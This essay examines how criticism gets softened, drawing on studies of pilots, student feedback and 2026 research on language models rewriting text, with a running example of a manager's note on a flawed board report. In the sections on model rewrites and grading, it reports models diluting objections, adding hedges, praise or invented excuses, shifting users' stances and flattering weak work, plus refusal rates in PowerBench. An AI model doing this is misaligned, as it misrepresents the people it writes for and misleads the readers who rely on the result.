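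The researchers sorted the requests into six types. The right-hand column of the table shows each type applied to the board report. In the last row, a "return" is an echo on the radar screen.

| Type of request | Pilots' example | Board report |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Redo the figure before Friday." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to redo the figure before Friday." |
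| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's redo the figure." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "How would you like to handle the figure?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to redo the figure." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "94% looks high." |

Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Both became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests, and obligation statements from 4% to 16% of first officers'. Yet even in high-risk situations, hints were first officers' most common kind of request. In those situations, they were also more indirect about a captain's highly embarrassing mistakes than about less embarrassing ones.

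The pattern was similar when pilots talked about their own next step. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a report on the same project, states that captains simply announced what they were going to do in 91% of such statements, while first officers asked for the captain's agreement in 57% of theirs.

Fischer and Orasanu repeated the study with 376 pilots from three European countries and found smaller differences between the ranks, although captains still tended to command and first officers to hint. But one group of European first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. In a comparison of male and female American pilots, rank mattered more than gender. So a junior employee who asks an assistant to soften a complaint about a director may already have softened it a good deal, and softening it again could turn a request into a hint.

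In the final study, 63 pilots rated how effective each type of request would be in getting them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains rated obligation statements, preferences and hints from first officers as more effective than commands. First officers rated obligation statements from captains as more effective than commands, queries and hints. Even in high-risk situations, pilots thought obligation statements were more effective than commands.

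The high ratings for first officers' hints are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers defined an effective request as one that suited the problem and also kept crew relations positive, so a hint could earn a high rating partly for being pleasant. The captains also rated the hints on paper, just after reading a description of the danger, so none of them had to work out from "looks mean" that there was a danger and that it was time to turn.

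Obligation statements have a clearer advantage because they say what needs to be done without invoking rank. For the board report, "We need to redo the figure before Friday" does this, although "we" could leave the author unsure who will do the work. "You'll need to redo the figure before the report can go to the board on Friday" leaves less doubt about who is responsible.

Pilots also rated requests that came with a reason, such as the problem or goal behind them, as more effective than requests without one and just as direct. An assistant therefore has little cause to cut "because it omits customers who cancelled" to make the note gentler or shorter. Keeping the reason may even make the demand easier to accept.

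### What harshness costs

Some readers can't use criticism that is too harsh. A tutor told Nancy, one of the students Treglia interviewed, that something in her essay was ridiculous and made no sense. Nancy said that when somebody treats her as stupid, "I don't understand anything anymore". She wanted someone to explain what was wrong and help her fix it. Kim, a student from South Korea, said he hated going to a language class whose teacher told him his writing was very bad and never encouraged anyone.

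These are reports of feelings, and some of Treglia's questions were leading. The interviews don't show that harsh comments made the essays worse. Treglia says that softening had no noticeable effect on how much or how well students revised. Students found it most helpful to get specific suggestions, some acknowledgment of their work and some choice about how to proceed. A critic can offer all of these without making a fault seem smaller. For example, the manager can let the author decide how to redraw the chart and still insist that the new version show the fall since March.

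Psychologists have run experiments on wise feedback, a way of adding encouragement to criticism. The critic gives the full criticism, explains that they have high standards, and assures the recipient that he or she can meet those standards. The name comes from Goffman, who used "wise" for people who see the full humanity of stigmatized people.

In the first experiment in *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), Black and White undergraduates wrote an essay and received detailed, mostly negative comments from a White reviewer. One group got only the criticism, a second also got some general praise for their enthusiasm and style, and a third was also told that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them. Among students who got only the criticism, Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer was biased. This difference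 was smaller when the reviewer added praise, and it disappeared when the reviewer mentioned high standards and gave the assurance. Black students were also least motivated when they got the criticism alone.

In a second experiment, when the reviewer mentioned only high standards, Black students no longer suspected more bias than White students did, but they were still less motivated. When the reviewer also gave assurance, neither difference remained. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) describe another experiment, in which assurance without high standards didn't help. They suggest that a high standard alone leaves students afraid they won't meet it, while telling them only that they can do better may imply that they could at best become mediocre.

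Yeager and colleagues also tested the idea in three randomized experiments in schools. In the first two, seventh-grade teachers gave students critical feedback, with or without a message about high standards and the student's ability to meet them. The message made students more likely to revise an essay in the first experiment and improved their final drafts in the second. The effects were generally stronger for African American students, especially those who distrusted the school. In the third experiment, the researchers taught high school students to see criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them, and African American students' grades rose.

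The long-term evidence is striking but thin. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) describes a later study by an overlapping team that included a pilot experiment with 88 seventh graders. According to the University of Texas at Austin, the intervention, a single message from a teacher, led to fewer discipline incidents the following year and higher college enrollment more than five years later. Because the teams overlapped and the sample was small, the study shouldn't count as an independent replication.

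The research also addressed a particular kind of mistrust, in which Black students had reason to wonder whether a White critic was judging them by a stereotype. In the laboratory experiments, the message of standards and assurance made no difference to White students, and it may do much less for two colleagues who already trust each other. The laboratory result is still useful for anyone who softens criticism, because the students got the message in addition to the criticism.

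The board note already sets a high standard, since the report can't go out with a bad figure, but it gives no sign that the manager thinks the author can fix it. The assistant could add one by writing, "The board will rely on this number, so it has to be right, and I know you can get it there by Friday." But if it adds this without asking, it may express confidence the manager doesn't have.

### Praise before and after criticism

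Many people soften criticism with a "praise sandwich", putting praise before and after it. The evidence on opening with praise is mixed. Black students in the first wise-feedback experiment gained little from general praise. Reviewing that work, Yeager and colleagues conclude that praise before criticism did no better for these students than criticism alone. They also warn that people often overpraise mediocre work, which students may take as a sign that a teacher expects little of them.

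Yet most of the students Treglia interviewed liked getting praise first, possibly because they got less of it than the students in Hyland and Hyland's earlier study. In that study, 44% of the comments were positive, twice the share in Treglia's, and Treglia suggests that so much praise may have seemed insincere. This is only a guess, since the two studies included just 20 students in total. Differences between the teachers could explain the students' different reactions just as well.

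A student may also like praise without understanding the criticism that follows it. Anthony, who had a C average, approved of a professor who began her criticisms with "it's good but". He took the opening to mean "you are doing fine". Erika, another student, was told more specifically that she had good ideas but needed to work on her sentence structure, and she repeated both points correctly. Ken said that the "but" in such comments "kind of negates the whole sentence".

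These are only three people's reactions, but they suggest that specific praise is safer. In the board report, "Great work overall" could sound like a judgment of the whole report, which the manager thinks is unfit to send. "The survey questions are clear" is only about the questions, so the author can believe it and also accept that the figure is meaningless. The praise still has to be true, and the manager has to believe it.

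None of these studies isolated the effect of praise after criticism, so they can't show whether it helps. Such praise is risky, though, if it replaces the demand as the last thing the author reads. A note that ends "Overall, this is a really strong report!" appears to withdraw the condition about Friday. Ending with "I can go through the cancellation data with you tomorrow" is just as friendly and gives the author no reason to think the figure is acceptable.

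### Safer and riskier devices

The first four devices in this table can make criticism easier to accept while keeping its substance. The last four can be just as polite, but the recipient may not be able to tell what is wrong, how serious it is or what to do.

| Device | Example for the board note | Likely effect on the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "The 94% figure is meaningless because it leaves out everyone who cancelled." | The author can check the objection and see why it is serious |
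| Specific fix | "Please recalculate it with those customers included." | The author knows what to change |
| Respect | "I'm sorry to raise this so late in the week." | The verdict stays the same |
| Assurance | "The board needs a reliable figure, and I know you can produce one." | The standard stays high |
| Hedge | "The figure may be somewhat incomplete." | The author can't tell tact from doubt |
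| Hint | "94% looks high." | The author has to guess the fault and the remedy |
| Question in place of a statement | "Did you consider customers who cancelled?" | The author can answer "yes" and change nothing |
| Generic praise | "Great work overall!" | The author may take it as the verdict on the whole report |

The evidence is uneven: several experiments support the claim that hedges are ambiguous, but the case for offering specific fixes rests mostly on interviews with 14 students. The pilots' ratings favor giving reasons, but nobody in that study had to act on the criticism. The case for assurance comes from experiments with students, many of whom had a particular reason to mistrust their critic.

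Even a safer device can add something the critic never said. "Include the customers who cancelled" follows from the manager's reason, but "Start the axis at zero" is only one way to fix the chart, and the manager may prefer another. The riskier devices also have honest uses. If the manager had written "I think the chart may be misleading", the hedge would have expressed real doubt, and removing it would have made the criticism harsher. A question is appropriate when the manager wants to know the answer, such as whether the company has satisfaction data from customers who cancelled.

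## How objections get lost when a language model rewrites a text

A language model can dilute a criticism without writing anything false, and the diluted version may still cover most of the original's topics.

### Six edits that dilute a criticism

Each edit in this table removes or weakens part of the board note's substance.

| Edit | Original | Rewrite | What the author no longer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
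| Omission | "The chart starts at 80, which hides the fall since March." | (nothing) | That the chart misleads |
| Merging specific faults into a general remark | The objections to the figure and the chart | "A few of the numbers could use another look." | Which numbers, and what is wrong with them |
| Added hedge | "The 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless." | "The 94% satisfaction figure may be meaningless." | That the manager is certain |
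| Lowered severity | "The 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless." | "The 94% satisfaction figure is slightly incomplete." | That the fault is serious |
| Demand turned into a suggestion | "This cannot go to the board on Friday until the figure is redone." | "It would be great to redo the figure by Friday." | That the report stays back otherwise |
| Main point buried under praise | The figure is the first objection | "It's clear, thorough and beautifully designed, and apart from the satisfaction figure it's ready to impress the board." | That the figure decides whether the report can go out |

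Merging objections can obscure what they were, even when it looks like concise editing. An author who reads "a few of the numbers could use another look" might check the arithmetic, confirm that 752 satisfied customers out of 800 is 94%, and change nothing.

Adding a hedge, as in "may be meaningless", keeps the fault as serious as the original one but makes the manager seem unsure that it exists. Lowering the severity, as in "slightly incomplete", makes the manager seem sure of a much smaller fault. Either change could persuade a busy author to leave the figure alone.

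Users can catch omitted or merged objections by counting the objections in both versions. Counting doesn't reveal a hedge, a milder adjective, a weakened demand or a buried point, because the objection is still there.

### A diluted version of the board note

Suppose the manager asks for a kinder version of the note and gets this:

> "Thanks for all your work on this report! It reads really well, and the board will find plenty to discuss. You might include cancelled customers for a fuller picture. There is no cost estimate yet. It could be worth revisiting before Friday."

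| Part of the note | In the rewrite | Severity before | Severity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 94% figure is invalid | "You might include cancelled customers for a fuller picture" | 3 | 1 |
| The chart is misleading | Missing | 2 | 0 |
| The cost estimate is missing | "There is no cost estimate yet" | 1 | 1 |
| The report stays back on Friday until the figure is right | "It could be worth revisiting before Friday" | 3 | 1 |

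This made-up rewrite uses every edit in the list except merging. Only the mildest objection, the one about the cost estimate, keeps its severity. It now has the firmest sentence in the note, so the author may well deal with it first. The note's last sentence makes this more likely, because "it" could refer to the cost estimate.

The opening also implies that the report will go to the board ("The board will find plenty to discuss"), but the manager has refused to allow that until somebody redoes the figure. The manager never said that the report reads well, either.

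Yet a manager who checks quickly will still find the cancelled customers, the cost estimate and Friday in the text. Researchers have found several of these edits in real rewrites, although they mostly asked the models to revise or polish other kinds of text.

### Essays that changed their meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined how language models change what people write in a writing experiment, in revisions of finished essays and in reviews of scientific papers.

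In the experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to write without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of their text. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

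The heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often than essays written without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 of every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 of every 100 from heavy users would be.

The model was probably not the only cause. Access to it was assigned at random, but users chose how much to rely on it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. In two conversations reproduced in the paper, heavy users themselves asked for a balanced text. One requested the thesis that people need some money for their basic needs but can't find true happiness through money alone. The other asked for an objective view, then a subjective one, and then a paragraph that treated both fairly.

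Heavy AI users rated their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and found the writing about equally hard. So a user's satisfaction with a rewrite is weak evidence that it says what the user meant.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that people rarely correct such drafts. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then received AI-generated versions. The researchers asked them to edit each version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the versions, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

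#### Finished essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether it is safer to write a text first and let a model only revise it. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three models to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

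The models were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku, which the paper labels 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others. All three are small, fast models, and their makers have since released newer ones. They received five kinds of instruction:

| Type of revision | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
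| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between a draft's list and its revision's list roughly measures how far the meaning has moved. The students' revisions moved a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions generally moved much further and mostly in the same direction.

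The models also replaced more of the students' words than the students did when revising. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 under the "minimal" instruction. That instruction was to rewrite the text, not to make small changes, so the result doesn't show that models ignore a request to change as little as possible.

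Even the grammar revisions moved the texts in a common direction, but they moved them much further when the model had the expert's feedback. One of the embedding programs measured a shift of 0.013 without the feedback and 0.042 with it for GPT-5 mini, and 0.012 and 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so following it would mean changing more than the grammar. A user who pastes in a text and asks only for corrections can expect a smaller change.

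A small change in wording can seriously distort an objection. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar revision changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. The revision still concludes that America isn't ready, but it drops "perhaps" and adds that this is true only until the country can introduce the cars efficiently. The student's doubts about the cars are now doubts about timing, and the new reason no longer supports the conclusion.

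The paper also prints several versions of an essay that strongly criticizes self-driving cars. Two of GPT-5 mini's revisions contain edits like those in the diluted board note:

| Student's draft | "Minimal" revision | Grammar revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are "proving" that the cars create more danger than their convenience is worth | "Early results suggest" that the convenience "may not outweigh the risks" | The trials "suggest" that this "may" be so |
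| The cars will be "more of a hindrance to society than a help" | The cars "present serious trade-offs" | The cars are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term" |
| Time and energy are "better spent" on cars with human drivers | "It would be wiser" to focus on those cars | Society should improve those cars "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing" |

The first row shows added hedges. In the second, the "minimal" revision makes the objection less severe, since even a great invention can involve serious trade-offs. The grammar revision in the last row says the student supports further testing, but the student never expressed that support.

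Some of these changes may have improved the essay. "Proving" was probably too strong for what the tests had shown, and a good teacher might have questioned it. GPT-5 mini's general revision also kept the verdict that the harms outweigh the benefits. The student's own revision kept the verdict too, but dropped a paragraph about the danger to disabled passengers. People omit objections when they revise their own work, but they can decide whether an objection still matters to them, while an assistant has to guess.

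The models' general revisions contained 37–54% more positive words than the drafts, but also 24–38% more negative ones, so the models didn't simply make the essays milder. The revisions still tended to favor self-driving cars, which is a problem of bias as well as dilution.

#### Reviews of scientific papers

Abdulhai and colleagues also analyzed reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review, and asked a language model to list up to three main weaknesses that each review found in the paper.

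About 14% of the human reviews listed lack of clarity as a main weakness, compared with 6% of the AI reviews. About 7% of the AI reviews questioned whether a method would work at a larger scale, compared with 3% of the human reviews. The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 out of 10 against 4.13. The paper's abstract describes this gap as a full point, but the difference is only 0.3.

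These results show that models and people tend to choose different objections to the same work. They don't show that a model removed a human reviewer's objections, because a model apparently wrote the reviews from the start. An assistant that rebuilds a complaint around the points it treats as most important could similarly change which objections stand out. For example, it might give the missing cost estimate more space than the invalid figure because boards usually care about costs.

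### What polishing removes

In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave messages to four small open models with an instruction much like one an angry user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." People had already rated some of the messages for toxicity, meaning how hostile or abusive they were. The researchers trained a separate program to estimate those ratings and used it to score both the originals and the polished versions.

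The models differed widely. Qwen3 14B replaced about 10% of the words, and the program's estimates remained 94% as accurate as on the originals. Llama 3.1 8B replaced 36%, and the estimates were only 42% as accurate. Mildly dismissive and openly hostile messages came out almost alike. Retraining the program on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost accuracy.

Someone who wants a kinder message wants to remove the hostility but keep the words that convey how serious the problem is. Llama 3.1 8B often removed those words too, deleting intensifiers such as "very" or "completely" from 65% of the messages that contained them.

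One of its edits changed "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". This removed the insult, but also the claim that a drunk person will be to blame. In the board note, a similar edit would turn "You left out every customer who cancelled" into "Some customers are missing from the data", and the author might wait for somebody else to fix it.

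The messages kept their topic and general sentiment almost perfectly, but the sentiment test had only three categories (positive, neutral and negative), so it could miss a weakened objection. If the objection to the 94% figure fell from severity 3 to severity 1, the sentence about it could still count as negative.

Rewriting may also remove the reasons for a criticism. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen found that when GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, the rewrites contained fewer causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", and more abstract nouns, such as "situation", than the originals. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, and the causal words became rarer even when the prompt asked the models to preserve the author's voice. A model that treated the board note this way might write "There are some issues with the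 satisfaction data", which replaces both the fault and the reason for it with the vague noun "issues". But counting causal words can't show that a reason is missing, because a sentence like "The figure excludes everyone who cancelled, which makes it meaningless" gives the full reason without using any of them.

The evidence on hedges is mixed. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) describes AI writing agents that add qualifications nobody asked for. In one case, a draft reported a change in delivery times, and the model added that this didn't mean the project had achieved its objectives. Telling a model not to write defensively reduced these additions but didn't eliminate them.

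Röttger and colleagues found, however, that AI made the writers of political paragraphs seem 7.8 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100. It also made their opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme, though the writers seemed 3.7 points less angry. Confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers who had sounded unsure and by 2.6 points for those who had already sounded confident. So models don't weaken every opinion they rewrite. An assistant might even make a tentative critic sound certain, which would also change the substance of the criticism.

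### Workplace emails that pass a test

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied messages much closer to the board note. They built a game in which the player works in human resources at an invented company and solves problems by email. In one scenario, the player turns down a new engineer's request for a private office. In another, two colleagues blame each other for missed deadlines. In a third, an engineer who has lost his job must understand what went wrong before the company will rehire him. GPT-4o played the recipients and judged whether each email had achieved its goal.

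The researchers analyzed more than 600 emails written by people and models, using another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate each email's empathy and formality from 1 to 7. People's emails varied widely, while the models' were mostly formal and empathetic. When models rewrote people's emails, they moved the emails toward that style and changed the curt ones most. The researchers checked the ratings against human judgments on only four emails.

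People passed 23.5% of the time. The best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54% of the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed between 22% and 28% of the time. Human drafts rewritten by a model often did better than emails written by people or models alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time with their own emails and almost 100% of the time when they rewrote a person's draft. The researchers report results for the rewritten drafts only by scenario.

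Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many of the human emails had the right message in the wrong tone. If so, the rewrites did what softening is supposed to do. But the pass rates can't confirm this, because the judge was given the scenario, the emails and the goal, and never compared a rewrite with its draft. A rewrite could therefore discard everything the person had wanted to say and still pass.

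The goals also rewarded agreement more than keeping an objection. In a scenario about returning to the office, the email passed if the employee agreed in writing to come in, whatever he thought. The two quarreling colleagues were supposed to reconcile only if the email didn't put all the blame on one of them. A player who believed one colleague was at fault would have had a better chance of passing by leaving that objection out.

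The diluted board note might do well on a test like this. Its author could agree that the report "could be worth revisiting", and a judge looking for agreement would pass the email, even though the 94% figure could still reach the board on Friday.

The rehiring scenario is a better test of criticism, because the engineer has to recognize the main problem and propose a way to fix it. With GPT-4o as the judge, having an AI rewrite human drafts helped least in this scenario. The benefit was clearer with other judges. With GPT-5.2, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 10% of the time alone and 62.5% when it rewrote human drafts. Because the results vary by judge, even this more demanding scenario doesn't settle how well rewrites convey criticism.

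Excerpts from the rewrites show how an objection or a demand might get lost. One player's email to the engineer listed "poor work ethic" among the core issues, but GPT-4o's rewrite opened by acknowledging "the effort and time" the engineer had put in. In the office scenario, a player wrote that the company was "very rigid" and made no exceptions to its policies, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite, the player congratulated the employee on his newborn son and wanted "to discuss our upcoming workplace changes".

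The paper prints only short excerpts of these emails, so the criticism and the rule may appear later in them. The game also barred players from suggesting that the engineer was lazy, which gave GPT-4o a good reason to cut "poor work ethic", whereas the manager who wrote the board note set no such limit.

#### Models that prefer subtler messages

Nguyen and colleagues also asked a range of models to compare pairs of emails and choose the better one. Stronger models tended to choose subtler emails, while weaker models favored more direct ones. The researchers call this "emergent tact", defining tact as handling a situation without saying too much or creating problems for later. Among emails that the two groups ranked very differently, the stronger models' favorites averaged 4.27 out of 7 for tact, compared with 3.84 for the weaker models' favorites. The pattern was clear in three of the five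 scenarios.

Using strong models to choose between softened versions of a criticism could be a problem. In the rehiring scenario, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash objected to the harshness of an email with phrases such as "early-2010s mock-up" and "final warning", while weaker judges praised the email as clear and specific. The engineer learns from the first phrase what was wrong with his design and from the second how serious his position is, but a milder email might leave out both.

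But tact in this study meant more than mildness. For the rehiring scenario, the scoring guide counted a very soft or apologetic tone as tactless because it plays down the mistake. In the private-office scenario, stronger models judged emails worse if they mentioned the new employee's higher salary to make the refusal easier to accept. Leaving out the salary removes a questionable argument without making the refusal less firm.

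### When a change in meaning is not a loss

Measures of how much a text has changed can mislead here, because softening is supposed to change it. Deleting the opening insult from the 50-word board note removes seven words (14%) but no substance. Replacing "meaningless" with "incomplete" changes only one word (2%), but it makes the worst fault sound like a small gap.

Embeddings can mislead in the same way. Van Nuenen measured the similarity between the personal stories and their rewrites and found averages from 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. He concluded that the models had mainly changed style rather than content. But the diluted board note could also score high, because it is still about the same report, customers and Friday.

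A rewrite can also move further from the original and become more useful, for instance by adding a specific fix that the manager agrees with.

Few researchers have asked a model to make a criticism kinder and then checked whether each objection was still there. The models in these studies mostly revised essays, personal stories or online comments, and the emails in the workplace game served other purposes. A model might lose more of the criticism when explicitly asked to make it kinder than when asked to polish it, because the request for kindness gives it a reason to hedge. Newer models might preserve more than the small ones tested by Abdulhai and colleagues and by Chen and Chen.

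It is also unclear how much a user can prevent by adding an instruction. In the stories that van Nuenen studied, asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic changes by about a third. Röttger and colleagues told models to preserve the writer's position on an issue, but this didn't significantly reduce the models' tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. When Chen and Chen asked for polishing that kept the exact tone, one model did not follow the request and another did so by changing almost nothing. Changing almost nothing in the board note would keep every objection, but it would also keep the insult.

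## How a rewrite comes to favor one side or impose false balance

A rewrite can keep every objection in the board note at its original severity and still misrepresent the manager. Suppose an assistant returns this version:

> "You've put together a thoughtful report, and I know how little time you had. Unfortunately, customers who cancelled were not captured, so the 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless. The chart starts at 80, no doubt to make it easier to read, but this hides the fall since March. There is no cost estimate. The report cannot go to the board on Friday until the figure is redone."

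The severity scores are still 3, 2 and 1 for the objections and 3 for the demand, so comparing the two versions objection by objection will show nothing missing. But the manager never called the report thoughtful, mentioned a lack of time or guessed why the chart starts at 80. The rewrite adds all three, so the manager now seems to be criticizing the report and defending its author at the same time.

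### Favoring the criticized party

The rewrite favors the author in four ways:

| Change | Wording | What the manager now seems to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Added praise | "You've put together a thoughtful report" | The author took care over the report |
| Invented excuse | "I know how little time you had" | Lack of time explains the faults |
| Assumed good intentions | "no doubt to make it easier to read" | The author wasn't trying to hide the fall |
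| Removal of who did it | "customers who cancelled were not captured" | Nobody in particular left them out |

The manager may know that some of this is false. Perhaps the author had three weeks and made the same omission last quarter. If the manager raises that at the author's next appraisal, the author can show a note in which the manager blamed the deadline.

The manager doesn't accuse the author of dishonesty in the original note, either. "You left out every customer who cancelled" describes what the author did but not why, and "hides" can describe a purpose or just an effect. An assistant that added "deliberately" would be unfair to the author and would misrepresent the manager, who left the motive open.

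Leaving out who did something is sometimes harmless. "The figure excludes every customer who cancelled" doesn't mention the author, but the author is the note's only reader and knows who calculated the figure. Saying that those customers "were not captured" is worse, because it suggests that a data system failed. Similarly, if a customer writes "Your agent hung up on me twice" and the rewrite says "My call was disconnected twice", the company may test its phone lines and never speak to the agent.

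If the assistant adds an excuse to the manager's note, such as that the author was short of time, the manager is vouching for something the assistant doesn't know. The assistant can have a decent reason for adding it, since it has heard only the critic's side and the excuse may well be true.

#### How models and instructors judge weak answers

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) suggests that some models lean toward praise and away from naming errors when they assess students' work. The study compared comments by instructors and by three models on 3,041 answers that computer science students at a Spanish university gave to open-ended questions. The models were DeepSeek V3.2 and small, fast versions of Qwen and Gemini. Each model received the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, but not the instructor's grade, and produced a score out of 10 and a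 written comment.

The differences were large for the weakest answers, which the instructors had graded from 0 to 2:

| Comments on the weakest answers | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Contain praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Point out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

The models mostly listed what an answer had left out and suggested improvements, rather than identifying misconceptions. For the board report, such a comment would be "The figure could also include customers who cancelled." A comment that named the misconception would be "You treated satisfaction among the customers who stayed as satisfaction among all customers." The author learns from the milder comment that the report is incomplete, but not that its main number is wrong.

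The models differed in how generously they graded. On average, Qwen graded 1.28 points higher than the instructors, Gemini graded almost the same as them, and DeepSeek graded 0.55 points lower. Yet DeepSeek included praise in 83.5% of all its comments, compared with 63.7% for the instructors. A strict grade can therefore come with a warm comment, and a student who read only the comment might not guess the grade.

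The researchers classified the comments by searching for typical wording, such as "incorrect" for a misconception, so they may have missed errors that a model explained in other words. The models' comments were also less than half as long as the instructors', which left less room to explain errors.

More importantly, the models in the study wrote their own feedback and had no existing criticism to soften, whereas an assistant rewriting the board note is given the manager's verdict. The study is evidence of how these models lean when they generate the content themselves. In a rewrite, that lean would most plausibly appear in whatever the model adds, such as a friendly opening line.

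#### Employers, institutions and their critics

A rewrite might also favor the more powerful party, for example by excusing a company more readily than an employee. No study seems to have tested this directly by giving models the same complaint with the roles reversed.

The closest evidence is about refusals. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The user was a newcomer, an established figure or a dominant one. If anything, the models were slightly less willing to help powerful users. Across all the requests, the odds of a refusal rose by about 36% with each step up in the user's standing, although the researchers couldn't detect the effect within any single type of request.

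The type of request mattered more. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, and 14.5% of those in which another party would lose power and the user would gain none. Some serious complaints are closer to the second type.

These figures don't measure whether the models weakened their responses to the requests they accepted. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal. If a model had dropped half the objections from a complaint about a director, its response would still have counted as help.

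### False balance and fair balance

A rewrite can also leave the blame unchanged but weaken the verdict by adding an opposing view. Researchers have studied this mainly in journalism, where reporters traditionally give both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention. This convention keeps reporters' preferences out of the news, but it produces false balance when the evidence strongly favors one side.

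In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for false balance in American coverage of global warming. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles that four leading newspapers published on the subject between 1988 and 2002. In that sample, 340 articles dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming. Climate scientists largely agreed that it was, but 53% of these 340 articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, an approach the researchers considered closest to the science.

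The researchers also found that 78% of 367 articles gave roughly equal attention to different views of what to do about warming, from cautious and voluntary measures to urgent and mandatory ones. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science was falsely balanced but objects that the paper conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is fair because people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about policy.

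The objection matters less for a rewrite. A news report should reflect the evidence, but a rewritten criticism should reflect the critic's views and decisions. The manager has decided that one bad figure should keep the report from the board. Reasonable people could disagree, but the note should state the manager's decision without arguing the other side.

#### What an opposing view does to readers

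An opposing view can influence readers even when they know how little support it has. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this in three experiments with film reviews, recruiting 195 to 301 people for each. Participants estimated the overall review scores of ten films, five that critics had mostly praised and five that had divided critics. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. One group also read two excerpts for each film, labeled as coming from its most positive and most negative reviews.

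People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films, even though the counts already showed how rare negative reviews of the good films were. The effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations and was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. In that experiment, people who read opposing excerpts gave the good films an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 89 among those who saw only the counts. The mediocre films scored about 54 in both groups.

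Koehler then recruited 402 people for an experiment on economic questions, using the votes of a real panel of economists. Participants who read one comment from each side thought the economists agreed less, even though they had also seen the percentages. On questions where the economists were nearly unanimous, these participants were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

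Suppose the rewritten board note says, "The 94% figure is meaningless because it excludes everyone who cancelled, although others might see it as a sign of strong loyalty among current customers." The verdict is still just as severe, but the author might take it less seriously than if it stood alone, and might wonder who the "others" are. Koehler measured how people judge a group's opinions, so the results apply only by analogy to a note from one person.

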